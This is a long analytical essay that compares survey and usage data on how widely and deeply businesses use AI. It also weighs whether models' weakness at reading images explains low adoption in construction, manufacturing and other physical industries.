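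The tasks also mostly involve text. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% say workers use it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Firms that use AI usually use it narrowly. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about, and 65% limited workers' use to three or fewer kinds of task.

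Workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms report using it in a business function. The first figure covers six months and the second covers two weeks, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that employees are ahead of their employers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* did find some firms where workers use AI without formal adoption by the firm, and others that have formally adopted AI but whose workers don't use it in their tasks.

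AI has changed little in many of the firms that use it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* includes national results from the same questions. In those results, about 10% of firms using AI said it had replaced a task an employee used to do, and 16% said it had replaced software or equipment. More than half (51.5%) chose "none of the above" from a list of effects that also included supplementing employees' work. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms use AI solely to augment tasks, but that figure must exclude many of the firms that reported no effect.

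Most firms using AI had not changed their operations to support it, such as by adding new workflows or training. These firms can't be in the dip of the productivity J-curve, because they haven't begun to redesign their work.

### Effects that firms and executives report

Tabarrok compares two Census Bureau surveys that asked businesses whether AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did. In the later survey, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These are shares of firms, so a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that cuts one.

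Firms that use AI in more functions tend to perform better commercially, and they are also more likely to report job cuts because of AI. These correlations don't show that AI caused either outcome. Successful firms may have more money and time to try AI, for example. Jarmin (2026), of the Census Bureau, cautions in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* that surveys like this one can hardly identify AI's causal effect, but points to research by McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson that found signs of a J-curve among US manufacturers, in which productivity falls after adoption before it rises.

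Executives report much more use of AI, but hardly more effect from it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. At most about one in six of the firms using AI could therefore have seen any change in productivity.

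More than two-thirds of these executives use AI themselves in a typical week, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. They expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7%. US executives expect a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. US employees who were asked the same questions expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). That is the highest adoption rate of all the surveys, and one percentage point more than in 2025. Among organisations that use AI, the share that say they are scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. But only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to operating profit,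 about the same as the year before, and 6% said it had contributed at least 5% of operating profit and described the value as significant.

Individuals are much more positive, and 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive. Both answers could be honest. If a manager writes a report in two hours instead of four and spends the other two on email, the manager is more productive but the firm's profit is no higher. People can also be wrong about how much time they save.

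The 6% classed as high performers differ most clearly from the rest in how they organise work. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, against a quarter of the others. The J-curve predicts this, but the group has only 92 respondents, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning workflows. The same people judged both the redesign and the results.

### Why the rates differ so much

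Allen compared three US surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls executives, firms employing 78% of workers used some form of AI, and firms employing 54% used language models. Yotzov and colleagues also used US answers from this survey.

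Allen thinks the two surveys report different rates of AI use mainly because they sample different firms. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 27% of the replies to the executive survey and 2% of the replies to the Census Bureau's. Large firms use AI more, so the executive survey should give a higher rate, and weighting by employment should raise that rate further.

This can explain only part of the difference. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also reports an employment-weighted rate of 32% for US firms in late 2025, so weighting closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Applying the Census Bureau's October 2026 rates to the executive survey's mix of firm sizes gives about 30%, whereas the executive survey's own unweighted rate was already 69% almost a year earlier.

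Differences in wording must explain some of the remaining 46 points. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, image processing and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. The Census Bureau asks one question about the last two weeks. Allen suggests that firms used to the Bureau's older, stricter wording may still think the question is about substantial use. But the executive survey's figure for language models alone, 54%, is still far above the Census Bureau's 32% for all AI.

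The results may depend heavily on who responds. A chief executive may know about a project that the person handling government surveys has never heard of, or may feel under pressure to say that the firm is keeping up. In the Census Bureau's survey, 10% to 11% of firms answered "do not know" in late 2025. If all of those firms used AI, the rate would have been about 28%, so respondents who admit they don't know account for only a small part of the difference.

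The worker survey helps to decide between the two. A firm has some AI use if any of its employees uses AI at work, so the employment-weighted rate for firms should be at least as high as the rate for workers. If 41% of workers used generative AI, the Census Bureau's 32% is too low as a measure of any use, though it may still be a fair measure of use that firms would recognise as part of their business. The Bureau's employment-weighted rate for firms where workers use AI in their tasks is 41%, which is high enough only if everyone at those firms used it. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but the share of employment in firms with some AI use was probably well above 41% in late 2025. The executives' 78% is a reasonable upper limit.

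Payment records don't depend on which firms answer a survey. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a customer as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the rate at 55.9% for September 2026, from a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses. Firms that choose a modern spending platform are probably younger and more digitally run than most, so their rate doesn't represent the whole economy. The measure also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's records are therefore better evidence of trends and rankings than of the overall adoption rate. They confirm that paid use has kept rising, that small firms lag, and that information and finance lead.

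McKinsey's 89% figure is the least suitable for describing ordinary firms. It is a share of respondents rather than firms, and 36% of respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The 1,719 responses come from 97 countries and are weighted by each country's share of world output.

Official rates in the EU and Canada are closer to the Census Bureau's than to the executives' 69%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Statistics Canada, which asks about AI used to produce goods or deliver services, found a rate of 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025, twice that of a year earlier. Eurostat also asks about a list of technologies, so using a list doesn't alone produce a rate as high as the executives'.

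### Whether business use is broad

Firms that employ about half of US workers, and possibly many more, now use AI somewhere in their business. Even in the survey with the lowest rates, four in ten firms with at least 250 employees say they use it. But nearly all firms are small, and most small firms still don't use AI or don't think what they do counts as using it.

In November 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Most firms that use AI use it in a few office functions and have changed nothing else. Even in McKinsey's sample of mostly enthusiastic organisations, most of those using AI have not begun to scale it, and most respondents see no effect on profit. Business use therefore lags behind what the models can do, but the lag is much larger in how extensively firms use AI and how much they gain from it than in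 how many have started. An explanation based on visual work has to account mainly for the limited use and low returns.

### Low-use industries and visual work

The industry rates appear at first to support the visual explanation. AI use is highest in software, finance and professional services, and lowest in construction, transportation, manufacturing and restaurants, where someone has to look at a site, a road, a machine or a plate of food. The rates by business function also fit, with much higher use in marketing and strategy than in production and distribution.

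Once physical work is set aside, the ranking of industries by AI use is a poor match for how much visual work they do. Restaurants use AI less than factories, though factories have far more drawings, gauges and inspections. Restaurants mostly need people to cook and carry, which even a model with perfect vision couldn't do. Health care depends heavily on scans and on looking at patients, yet its AI use is above the national average. Within health care, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The difference could easily come from paperwork, since both kinds of provider have to look at patients.

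Professional services would be a good sector for testing the idea, because it includes lawyers and accountants, who work mainly with text, and engineers, who work with drawings. But Allen notes that the published figures don't separate these professions.

Ramp's records rank industries somewhat differently from the Census Bureau's survey. Manufacturing comes third in Ramp's records among the seven industries that the FRED Blog ranks, above retail and health care, but it is well below health care in the Census survey. The samples differ so much that neither order is clearly right, and the rankings vary too much to support a precise claim about the role of visual work.

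A bigger problem for the visual explanation is that more than nine in ten construction firms don't report using AI for anything, even though the Census Bureau now counts any use in any function. Every construction firm sends emails, writes quotes and chases invoices, and AI's poor vision is no reason to avoid using a chatbot for those tasks. If poor vision were the main obstacle, builders would use AI for this text work about as often as other small firms do. The chaining argument partly answers this objection, because text tasks scattered between visual ones are less worth handing over, but it hardly applies when a builder spends a whole evening on invoices.

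Other differences between these industries could produce the same ranking. Builders and restaurants have fewer people at desks, so there is less for a language model to do and less chance that someone tries one. They also tend to have lower output per worker, fewer digital records and smaller offices than finance firms. Firms that don't plan to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to their business, which could reflect almost any of these differences.

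Purchasing is an exception among the functions because it consists largely of orders, contracts and invoices, yet it has one of the lowest rates of AI use, along with production and distribution. Part of the reason may be that many small service firms do little or no purchasing, production or distribution. If so, the low rates are weak evidence of what AI can do in those functions.

Adoption is low in physical industries, but some firms there report saving money with AI. Among organisations that use AI in a given function, McKinsey's respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Those firms may be the few with an unusually suitable task, and their AI may be forecasting software or a specialised inspection camera. Even so, low adoption in these industries doesn't mean that AI fails whenever a firm tries it.

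## Surveys of firms: kinds of AI used and stated obstacles

Several statistical agencies also ask firms which kinds of AI they use and what stops them from using more. Firms use AI for text much more often than for recognising images, as the visual explanation predicts. The obstacles they report are a lack of skills, privacy concerns, cost and having no use for AI. But none of the answers they can choose from is about images, so a firm that gave up on AI because the AI misread drawings would have to choose a different reason.

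### AI for text and AI for images

The ONS, Britain's statistics office, gives businesses a list of technologies and counts a business as an AI user if it ticks any of them. In June 2026, 18% of businesses with at least ten employees used large language models, and 16% used AI to create visual content. Only 6% used machine learning to process images.

The EU and Canada show a similar gap. The EU figures below come from Eurostat, as reported by TechRound for 2023 and by Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) for 2025. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) and the agency's 2024 results give each type of AI as a share of the firms that use AI. The table multiplies those shares by the adoption rate to get shares of all firms.

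| Share of all firms using AI for | EU, 2023 | EU, 2025 | Canada, 2024 | Canada, 2026 | UK, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing text | 2.9% | 11.8% | 1.6% | 6.6% | – |
| Generating text, or any use of large language models | 2.1% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 18% |
| Recognising or processing images | 2.2% | under 7.2% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 6% |
| Machine or computer vision | – | – | 0.3% | 0.9% | – |
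| Generating images or other media | – | 9.5% | – | – | 16% |

The limit of 7.2% is the EU rate for speech recognition, the fourth most common type in 2025, which image recognition did not reach.

Comparisons across countries are rough. Canada's survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees and covers only AI used to produce goods or deliver services. Its image category also includes "pattern recognition", which needn't involve pictures. Eurostat's narrower category covers technologies "identifying objects or persons based on images", according to EU Reporter.

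A more serious problem is that vision-language models fit under both the language-model and image headings. An office that photographs a floor plan and asks ChatGPT about it would probably tick "large language models". The image rows therefore mainly count specialised systems, such as inspection cameras. None of these surveys shows how many firms give images to a general model.

Two other surveys asked more directly about tasks and found the same preference for text. *AI Adoption Research*, a 2025 British government survey, found that 85% of businesses using AI used it for language processing and text generation. Western Standard reports that in a Canadian federal survey, 45% of businesses using AI used it for research and drafting documents, and 4% used it for analysing video or images.

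### Image recognition before chatbots

In earlier surveys, more firms used AI for images than for language. *US Census data finds low AI adoption rates among US businesses* (Tech Brew, 2020) reports that 1.7% of firms used computer vision and 1.2% used natural language processing. In the EU, slightly more firms still used image recognition than language generation in 2023. In an older table from INE, Spain's statistics office, about 41% of AI-using firms had image recognition and 19% had language generation. In a later INE table, the shares were 30% and 38%.

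In Canada, the share of AI-using firms that use image recognition fell from 21.8% in 2024 to 14.0% in 2026, but the share of all firms using it doubled because AI use as a whole tripled. Use of text analytics quadrupled over the same two years. Most new AI users adopted it for something other than images, so image recognition's share among AI users could fall without firms giving it up.

Professional services changed in a similar way. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2024) found that image or pattern recognition was the most common use in that sector, at 47% of AI-using firms. By 2026, data analytics and text analytics were the two most common uses.

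Over the latest year, the shares of all Canadian firms using image recognition and language models both roughly doubled, with language models growing slightly faster, while the share using text analytics grew by about half. These figures are volatile, though. Statistics Canada reported that image recognition fell by almost half among AI-using firms between 2024 and 2025, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in what firms do. Still, the Canadian data don't suggest that image AI has stalled.

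Firms may use AI less for images than for text because models read images too badly to be useful. But a gap would be likely even if models read images perfectly, because every firm writes emails and few have a production line to watch. The agencies' surveys can't separate these explanations because they don't limit the question to firms with images to process.

Nearly as many British firms use image generation as language models, so firms are willing to use AI for some visual work. But this doesn't show that they trust models to interpret images. Making a picture for an advertisement is quite different from reading a wiring diagram, and the picture is much quicker to check.

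British firms that process images with AI appear to have put it to practical use. Among these firms, 53% report effects on administrative or clerical roles, and the same share report effects on creative or design roles. Among firms that use machine learning on other data, administrative or clerical roles are the most commonly affected, at 41%.

### Reasons for not using AI

*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's advisory AI Council, gives Eurostat's 2025 figures on firms' reasons. Among EU firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 70% lacked the expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about data protection. Only 18% said AI wouldn't be useful to them.

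Firms that have considered AI but don't use it make up 11% of all EU firms with at least ten employees. Another 20% already use AI, and the remaining 69% or so have never considered it. Eurostat doesn't ask that last group why. Of the firms that considered AI but don't use it, 70% cite lack of expertise, which is under 8% of all firms. Euronews (2026) reports that among all firms with 50 to 249 employees, 6.4% cite incompatible equipment, software or systems, and 5.7% cite cost.

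Other agencies ask more firms about obstacles to using AI, and the most common answer is that AI isn't relevant to them. In Canada, 40% of businesses say this. Far fewer name a specific barrier, the most common being cybersecurity or privacy (13.4%) and cost (10.6%). In Britain, 41% of businesses with at least ten employees report no barriers. Lack of expertise is among the most common barriers, cited by about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees, and 7% to 14% cite cost, depending on their size. Earlier ONS research found that many firms had difficulty identifying a use for AI.

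*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that most US firms with no plans to use AI considered it inapplicable to their business. The share was 80.9%, according to Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of research. Inapplicability was still the most common reason two years later, followed by a lack of knowledge about what AI can do, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce.

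None of the obstacles these agencies report is that AI can't handle drawings, images or physical work. *Proposed Supplement Questions*, the public draft of the US questionnaire for 2023–24, lists eight reasons for not using AI: it isn't applicable; the firm lacks skilled workers, data or knowledge of what AI can do; the technology is too expensive or "not mature"; laws restrict it; or "other". A builder whose chatbot had misread a floor plan and a solicitor whose chatbot had invented a court case might both choose "not mature", so that answer doesn't separate visual failures from textual ones.

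### What "not applicable" could conceal

The answer "not applicable to this business" could easily hide a visual limit. An electrician who believes that AI can write letters but can't look at a fuse box could reasonably give it. So could one who thinks the obstacle is that AI can't do manual work, or one who has never thought about AI.

Some firms may have misunderstood what they were asked. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes a Bureau document saying that some respondents thought its old question about using AI "in producing goods or services" didn't apply to them, because they didn't see their business as producing either. That question asked whether firms used AI, not why or why not, but the confusion shows how loosely people can interpret a survey's wording.

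In the Canadian results, 41% of businesses with one to four employees said AI was "not relevant" to them, compared with 21% of those with at least 100. This is some evidence against visual work being the main reason for that answer. A large builder has at least as many drawings as a small one, so if drawings were the main reason, large firms should give the answer about as often. Large and small firms are in different industries, which could account for part of the difference, but a simpler explanation is that a large firm has more office work and more people who might think of a use for AI.

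Firms also seem to discover obstacles by using AI. Information and cultural industries have the highest rate of AI use in Canada, at 42%, and also report obstacles most often. Among firms in these industries, 31% cite cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier, 24% cite cost, 22% regulation and 21% a lack of skilled workers. A construction firm that has never tried AI can't know whether a model would misread its drawings. So when industries that barely use AI don't complain about vision, that is only weak evidence that vision isn't a problem there.

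The answers a survey offers also affect which obstacles people report. Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* describes a survey of individuals, 101 of whom explained in their own words why they hadn't used a chatbot. Most said they had no need for one. Moments later, Inflection AI showed the same people 25 possible reasons, and they endorsed many of them. If an agency added "AI can't read our drawings" to its list, many firms would probably tick it, including some that had never tried using AI to read drawings.

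### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known evidence that AI disappoints businesses is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), an interview-based report that said 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote it with Project NANDA, a group that came out of MIT and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Kahn (2025) reported in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the figure drove down the shares of many technology companies.

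Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune (2025), which made the report famous, gave the numbers as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, and *The Deployment Wall* (2026) repeated them. Ali and colleagues call the report a study of roughly 300 deployments, but Challapally and colleagues say their figures on pilots come from individual interviews.

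The 95% figure refers only to custom or task-specific AI tools. Of the organisations covered, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, points out that the 95% includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to implement a tool successfully.

General-purpose chatbots did much better. Half of the organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Futuriom, 2025) calls this decent success. At more than 90% of the companies, workers regularly used personal AI tools for work.

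Challapally and colleagues also define success in more than one way. In their summary, the 5% are organisations whose tools reached production. In a note beside the chart, they require that users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, they require measurable performance indicators and say they measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved each clerk an hour a week could reach production without having the effect described in the note. BigDATAwire similarly complains that the method counts pilots as failures if they brought some benefit but no sustained profit gain.

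If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations. The sample wasn't random, but even if it had been, a standard 95% confidence interval for three organisations would run from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin calls a quarter of pilots succeeding "very impressive" given the strict definition and the AI models of 2024. But that figure would come from only about ten organisations with pilots. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7% and 65%, so the report can't support an optimistic reading any better than a pessimistic one.

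There is also no comparison group. Goedecke argues that about 95% of hard corporate IT projects fail, whatever the technology. That number is doubtful too, but we can learn little about AI from a high failure rate unless other ambitious software projects fail less often.

### The causes that Challapally and colleagues name

Challapally and colleagues attribute the failures to a "learning gap" rather than to model quality or regulation, meaning that most tools don't remember feedback, adapt to the firm's way of working or improve with use. One corporate lawyer they cite preferred ChatGPT for drafting to the contract analysis tool on which her organisation had spent $50,000, although the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. She trusted neither for sensitive contracts, partly because ChatGPT repeated mistakes she had already corrected. Since all of this is text work, better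 vision wouldn't have helped her.

Their own survey fits this conclusion less well. Users and executives ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most frequent obstacle, followed by concerns about the quality of the model's output. Challapally and colleagues attribute those concerns to missing context, which is plausible for the lawyer. But misread invoices and drawings would also count as poor output, and the published results don't separate the two causes.

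Challapally and colleagues asked users which tasks they trusted AI with and which they avoided, so users could have mentioned images, but the report contains no complaints about images. It lists document automation for contracts and forms among the successes, and tools with complex internal logic among the failures. The sample may have included few people who work with drawings, and the team found almost no adoption to ask about in energy and materials.

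Their diagnosis also favours their own work. Wiblin notes that all four people behind the report were building or selling AI agent systems, which the report recommends as the remedy, and that it names NANDA as one such system. The diagnosis may still be right. *The Deployment Wall* cites 65 expert interviews by the research organisation RAND in 2024, which also traced failed AI projects largely to organisational causes. RAND's interviewees had no stake in NANDA, though they too could have misjudged the causes.

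### Whether a firm would recognise a visual limit

Self-reports are good evidence of what people believe about AI, and those beliefs affect what firms buy. If 40% of Canadian businesses think AI is irrelevant to them, most of those won't try it, however well it reads drawings. At such firms, beliefs about AI may hold back its use more than its actual limitations do.

Firms are much less able to identify technical causes. TechInformed reports that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. The reasons firms give for not using AI are unlikely to be more reliable, since many of these firms have no experience with it.

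People who run AI systems every day are better placed to identify the obstacles. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners with agents in regular use, which found that reliability was the main barrier. Most allowed their agents only a few steps before a person had to intervene. Misread images could be one source of that unreliability, along with misread text, forgotten instructions and failed connections to other software. If a plumber is sent to the wrong pipe after a damage claim, the manager can see the mistake but not its cause. To find out whether the model misread the photograph or the tenant's letter, somebody has to compare both with what the model wrote.

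## Task ratings and usage records: how much work involves images

Surveys of firms don't measure how much work involves drawings, photographs or scans. Researchers have instead rated how far AI could help with the tasks in each occupation, and studied records of what people send to chatbots. Neither method has yet produced a good estimate of the share of work that depends on images. The usage records show that many people attach images for convenience. In one audit, the image was unnecessary in about 70% of the conversations that included one.

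### How exposure ratings treat images

Exposure studies usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into almost 19,000 tasks. A person or a language model then estimates how much time AI would save on each task without lowering the quality of the result. Studies often use a language model because there are so many tasks. A task counts as exposed if the time saved passes a threshold, and an occupation's exposure depends on how many of its tasks are exposed.

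In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate every task three times: once for a text-only model, once for a text-only model connected to other software, and once for a multimodal model, which can also take in and produce images, audio and video. Each rating put the time saved in one of five bands, from 10% or less to more than 75%. In the instructions' examples for a multimodal model, managing construction work that occasionally requires reading blueprints belonged in the 10–25% band, and appraising a property with the help of photographs belonged in the 25–50% band.

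The gap between the multimodal and text-only ratings could indicate how much images matter. If a task scored 10–25% for a text-only model and 50–75% for a multimodal one, it would probably depend on more than text. Comparing the ratings for all 18,786 tasks would roughly show where visual work occurs across the economy, but Mertens and colleagues didn't publish that comparison. They used only the text-only rating to choose tasks for the next stage of their study, keeping the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) where a text-only model might save more than 10% of the time.

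Such a map would also have several faults. The instructions required the multimodal rating to be at least as high as the text-only one, so random errors would tend to widen the gap, and images would seem to add something even if they added nothing. Part of any gap would come from making pictures and handling sound, which have little to do with reading a drawing. GPT-4 rated the tasks without attempting them, and its instructions were to consider technology that might arrive within two years. A high multimodal rating would therefore partly be a forecast that models will read images well enough, which is the point in dispute.

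The other 37.4% of tasks include some that need hands, special equipment or a conversation in person, so not all of them can be treated as visual work. Many of the tasks that passed the threshold are only partly textual. The percentages also count tasks rather than hours, so a report that someone writes once a year counts as much as a check they make every morning.

Svanberg and colleagues list 420 tasks that computer vision might take over, which is the closest thing to a direct count of work that involves images. But a builder who prices a roof from a drawing does more than classify images.

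### What workers thought of AI's answers

Mertens and colleagues then tested 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, on 6,648 of the tasks that passed their threshold. They had GPT-5 write scenarios of about 150 words based on each task, and rejected any scenario that needed information from elsewhere or an output other than text. The models answered the scenarios in up to 700 words.

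People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. They didn't know that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits. The team replaced about 43% of the initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible answers and similar problems. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios.

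Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Success rates fell only slightly with task length, by about 6.6 percentage points for a task ten times as long. On the software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, success falls about four times as steeply, on the scale both teams used to fit their curves. Time horizons may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary office work, where AI succeeds at long tasks more often than the horizons suggest and at short tasks less often. The leading models of 2024 and 2025 would have reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

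None of the scenarios included an image, so poor vision can't explain any of these failures. The models had all the relevant facts in writing, and in 2025 the best of them still failed almost three in ten of the 90-minute tasks. Newer models probably do better. Mertens and colleagues calculate that leading models would succeed at 88% to 97% of tasks like these by 2030 if progress continued at the same pace, which they consider an optimistic assumption. If models improve more slowly at reading images than at these text tasks, visual steps will account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

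Surprisingly, success rates were highest in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0%) and construction and extraction (68.4%), and much lower in computing and mathematics (55.6%), architecture and engineering (55.1%) and law (49.8%). Screening had already removed the mainly physical tasks, and those that remained had become purely written. A repair that would normally start with a look at the machine might become a paragraph listing its symptoms, so the model would not need to identify them visually.

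This could support the visual explanation, because models do well at a mechanic's work once someone has described what the mechanic would see. But it also suggests that building firms have plenty of written work that AI could do now, even though few of them report using it. The construction result comes from only 133 scenarios, and builders may judge text less strictly than lawyers do. Even so, these ratings provide no evidence that AI is worse at paperwork for physical trades than at office paperwork.

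### What people ask about images

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) studied 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded at least one image to Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from short summaries written by a language model and did not look at the images in their main analysis. The model then labelled each conversation with the one or two abilities the request required, from a list of ten that included recognising objects, reading text in an image and writing code. About 74% of conversations required more than one ability.

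The ten most common pairs make up just under half of the conversations. The last column of the table below compares each pair's share of the conversations with its share of 866 tasks that Ye and colleagues found in published benchmarks for models that read images. A ratio of 1 means that a pair is as common in the benchmarks as in real use.

| Abilities the request called for | Share of image conversations | Benchmark coverage relative to demand |
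| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and writing text | 8.4% | 0.22 |
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 3.12 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 1.26 |
| Recognition and writing text | 5.4% | 1.91 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 5.0% | 1.92 |
| Recognition and writing code | 3.9% | 0.09 |
| Recognition and data analysis | 2.7% | 0.39 |
| Reading text in images and recognition | 2.3% | 2.00 |
| Reading text in images and writing text | 2.1% | 0.43 |
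| Reasoning and writing code | 2.0% | 0.11 |

The most common pair, knowledge and writing text, accounts for 3,563 of the 42,617 conversations (8.4%) and 16 of the 866 benchmark tasks (1.8%). Its share of the benchmark is therefore about 0.22 times its share of conversations. The benchmark would need about 72 such tasks to match real demand.

Benchmarks mostly cover requests with a short answer, such as how many objects are in a picture or what a diagram implies. People often want a finished product, such as a working web page built from a sketch or a report based on a screenshot of a document. Only five of the 866 tasks match the two pairs that involve writing code, and these involve work such as recreating a chart or adjusting a page's style. A model could therefore do very well on visual benchmarks and still be poor at the work people give it, or the reverse.

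The ratio shows only how often a kind of task appears. Sixteen well-designed tasks could measure an ability better than 200 careless ones. The calculation also weights every task equally, whether every AI company uses the benchmark or none does. The demand figures come from 2024, when models were much weaker, while the benchmark catalogue runs to May 2026.

The most common pair includes no visual ability. People in these conversations often uploaded a document, a note or a screenshot and wanted help with what it said. Two people reviewed 200 of the conversations and judged whether each task could reasonably have been done from text alone. They judged that 30% needed the image. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 24% and 36%.

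Counting uploads therefore overstates the amount of visually grounded work by about a factor of three. If 10% of conversations included an image, about 3% of all conversations would be visually grounded. The actual share of conversations with images is unknown because Ye and colleagues compared them with an equally large sample of text-only conversations rather than with all conversations.

The other 70% still depend on how well a model reads images. Someone who sends a screenshot of a spreadsheet could have typed out the numbers instead, but once they send the image, a misread digit would spoil the answer. Poor vision could therefore discourage people from using AI for many tasks beyond the visually grounded ones. But software that extracts text from images, or an easy way to share the original file, would solve many of these problems without any improvement in how models interpret images.

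People also seem to ask for a wider range of things when they attach an image. In one comparison, a statistical test based on text-only conversations classed 76% of image conversations as unlike them, while a test based on image conversations classed 43% of text-only conversations as unlike them. The difference remained after Ye and colleagues removed words such as "image" and "chart". Records of text conversations alone would therefore miss some of what people want from AI.

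This evidence is weakest on business use. Microsoft's sample left out enterprise, educational and commercial accounts. Ye and colleagues repeated their analysis on 23,413 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 and early 2025, but neither sample shows how often an engineer or an insurance adjuster attaches a drawing or a photograph at work.

### Records of business use

OpenAI has much better data on businesses. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's centrally managed product for organisations. They used an automated system to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. The messages were sent six months after each organisation started using the product.

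In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical work on computers and other digital systems. These two kinds of task, along with drafting messages, also accounted for large shares of all messages. Writing and digital work were among the most common uses in every major industry group, although finance firms did more financial and tax work, and manufacturers did less sales and marketing, than some others.

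The 60 categories include creating and editing images, but not reading them. If a technician sent a photograph of a cracked bearing and asked what had caused the damage, the message would probably count as mechanical advice, just as it would if the technician had described the crack in words. The heavy use for writing could therefore involve a lot of image reading or almost none, since even a request for documentation could have started with a photograph.

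Chatterji and colleagues also compared US public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise with those that hadn't. Among firms of similar size in the same broad industry, those with more buildings and equipment per employee were less likely to adopt it, as we would expect if AI were less useful for physical and visual work. But within much narrower industries this difference almost disappeared, so a manufacturer with more machinery than its close competitors was about as likely to adopt as they were. The obstacle therefore seems to be shared across an industry, and industries differ in their records, staff and customs as well as their equipment. Some firms counted as non-adopters may use another company's AI.

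Firms that had adopted the product by June 2025 were generating about four times as much output from it by March 2026, so the number of image requests could have grown a great deal even if their share had fallen.

Anthropic (2026) takes a similar approach in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, classifying conversations by what Claude produces. Work conversations most often led to a document or report (20%), followed by an explanation (9%), an email draft (7%) and an analysis or summary (6%). These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Images and graphics are one output category, but the main results don't show how often people gave Claude an image to read.

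Many businesses use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model without a chat window. In the September 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic reported that coding was a major use of both the API and the chat product, and that coding and office administration made up a larger share of API use than of chat use. In the next edition, Anthropic reported that business use of the API had become more concentrated in a few tasks between August and November 2025. In February 2026, coding was still moving from chat to more automated work through the API, according to Anthropic.

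Coding, the most common business use, needs little vision because code is text. Office administration is harder to interpret because it could include reading scanned invoices and handwritten forms. A business that automates this work can also use separate software to convert the scans to text and send Claude only the text, in which case a count of the images Claude received would miss the visual part of the job.

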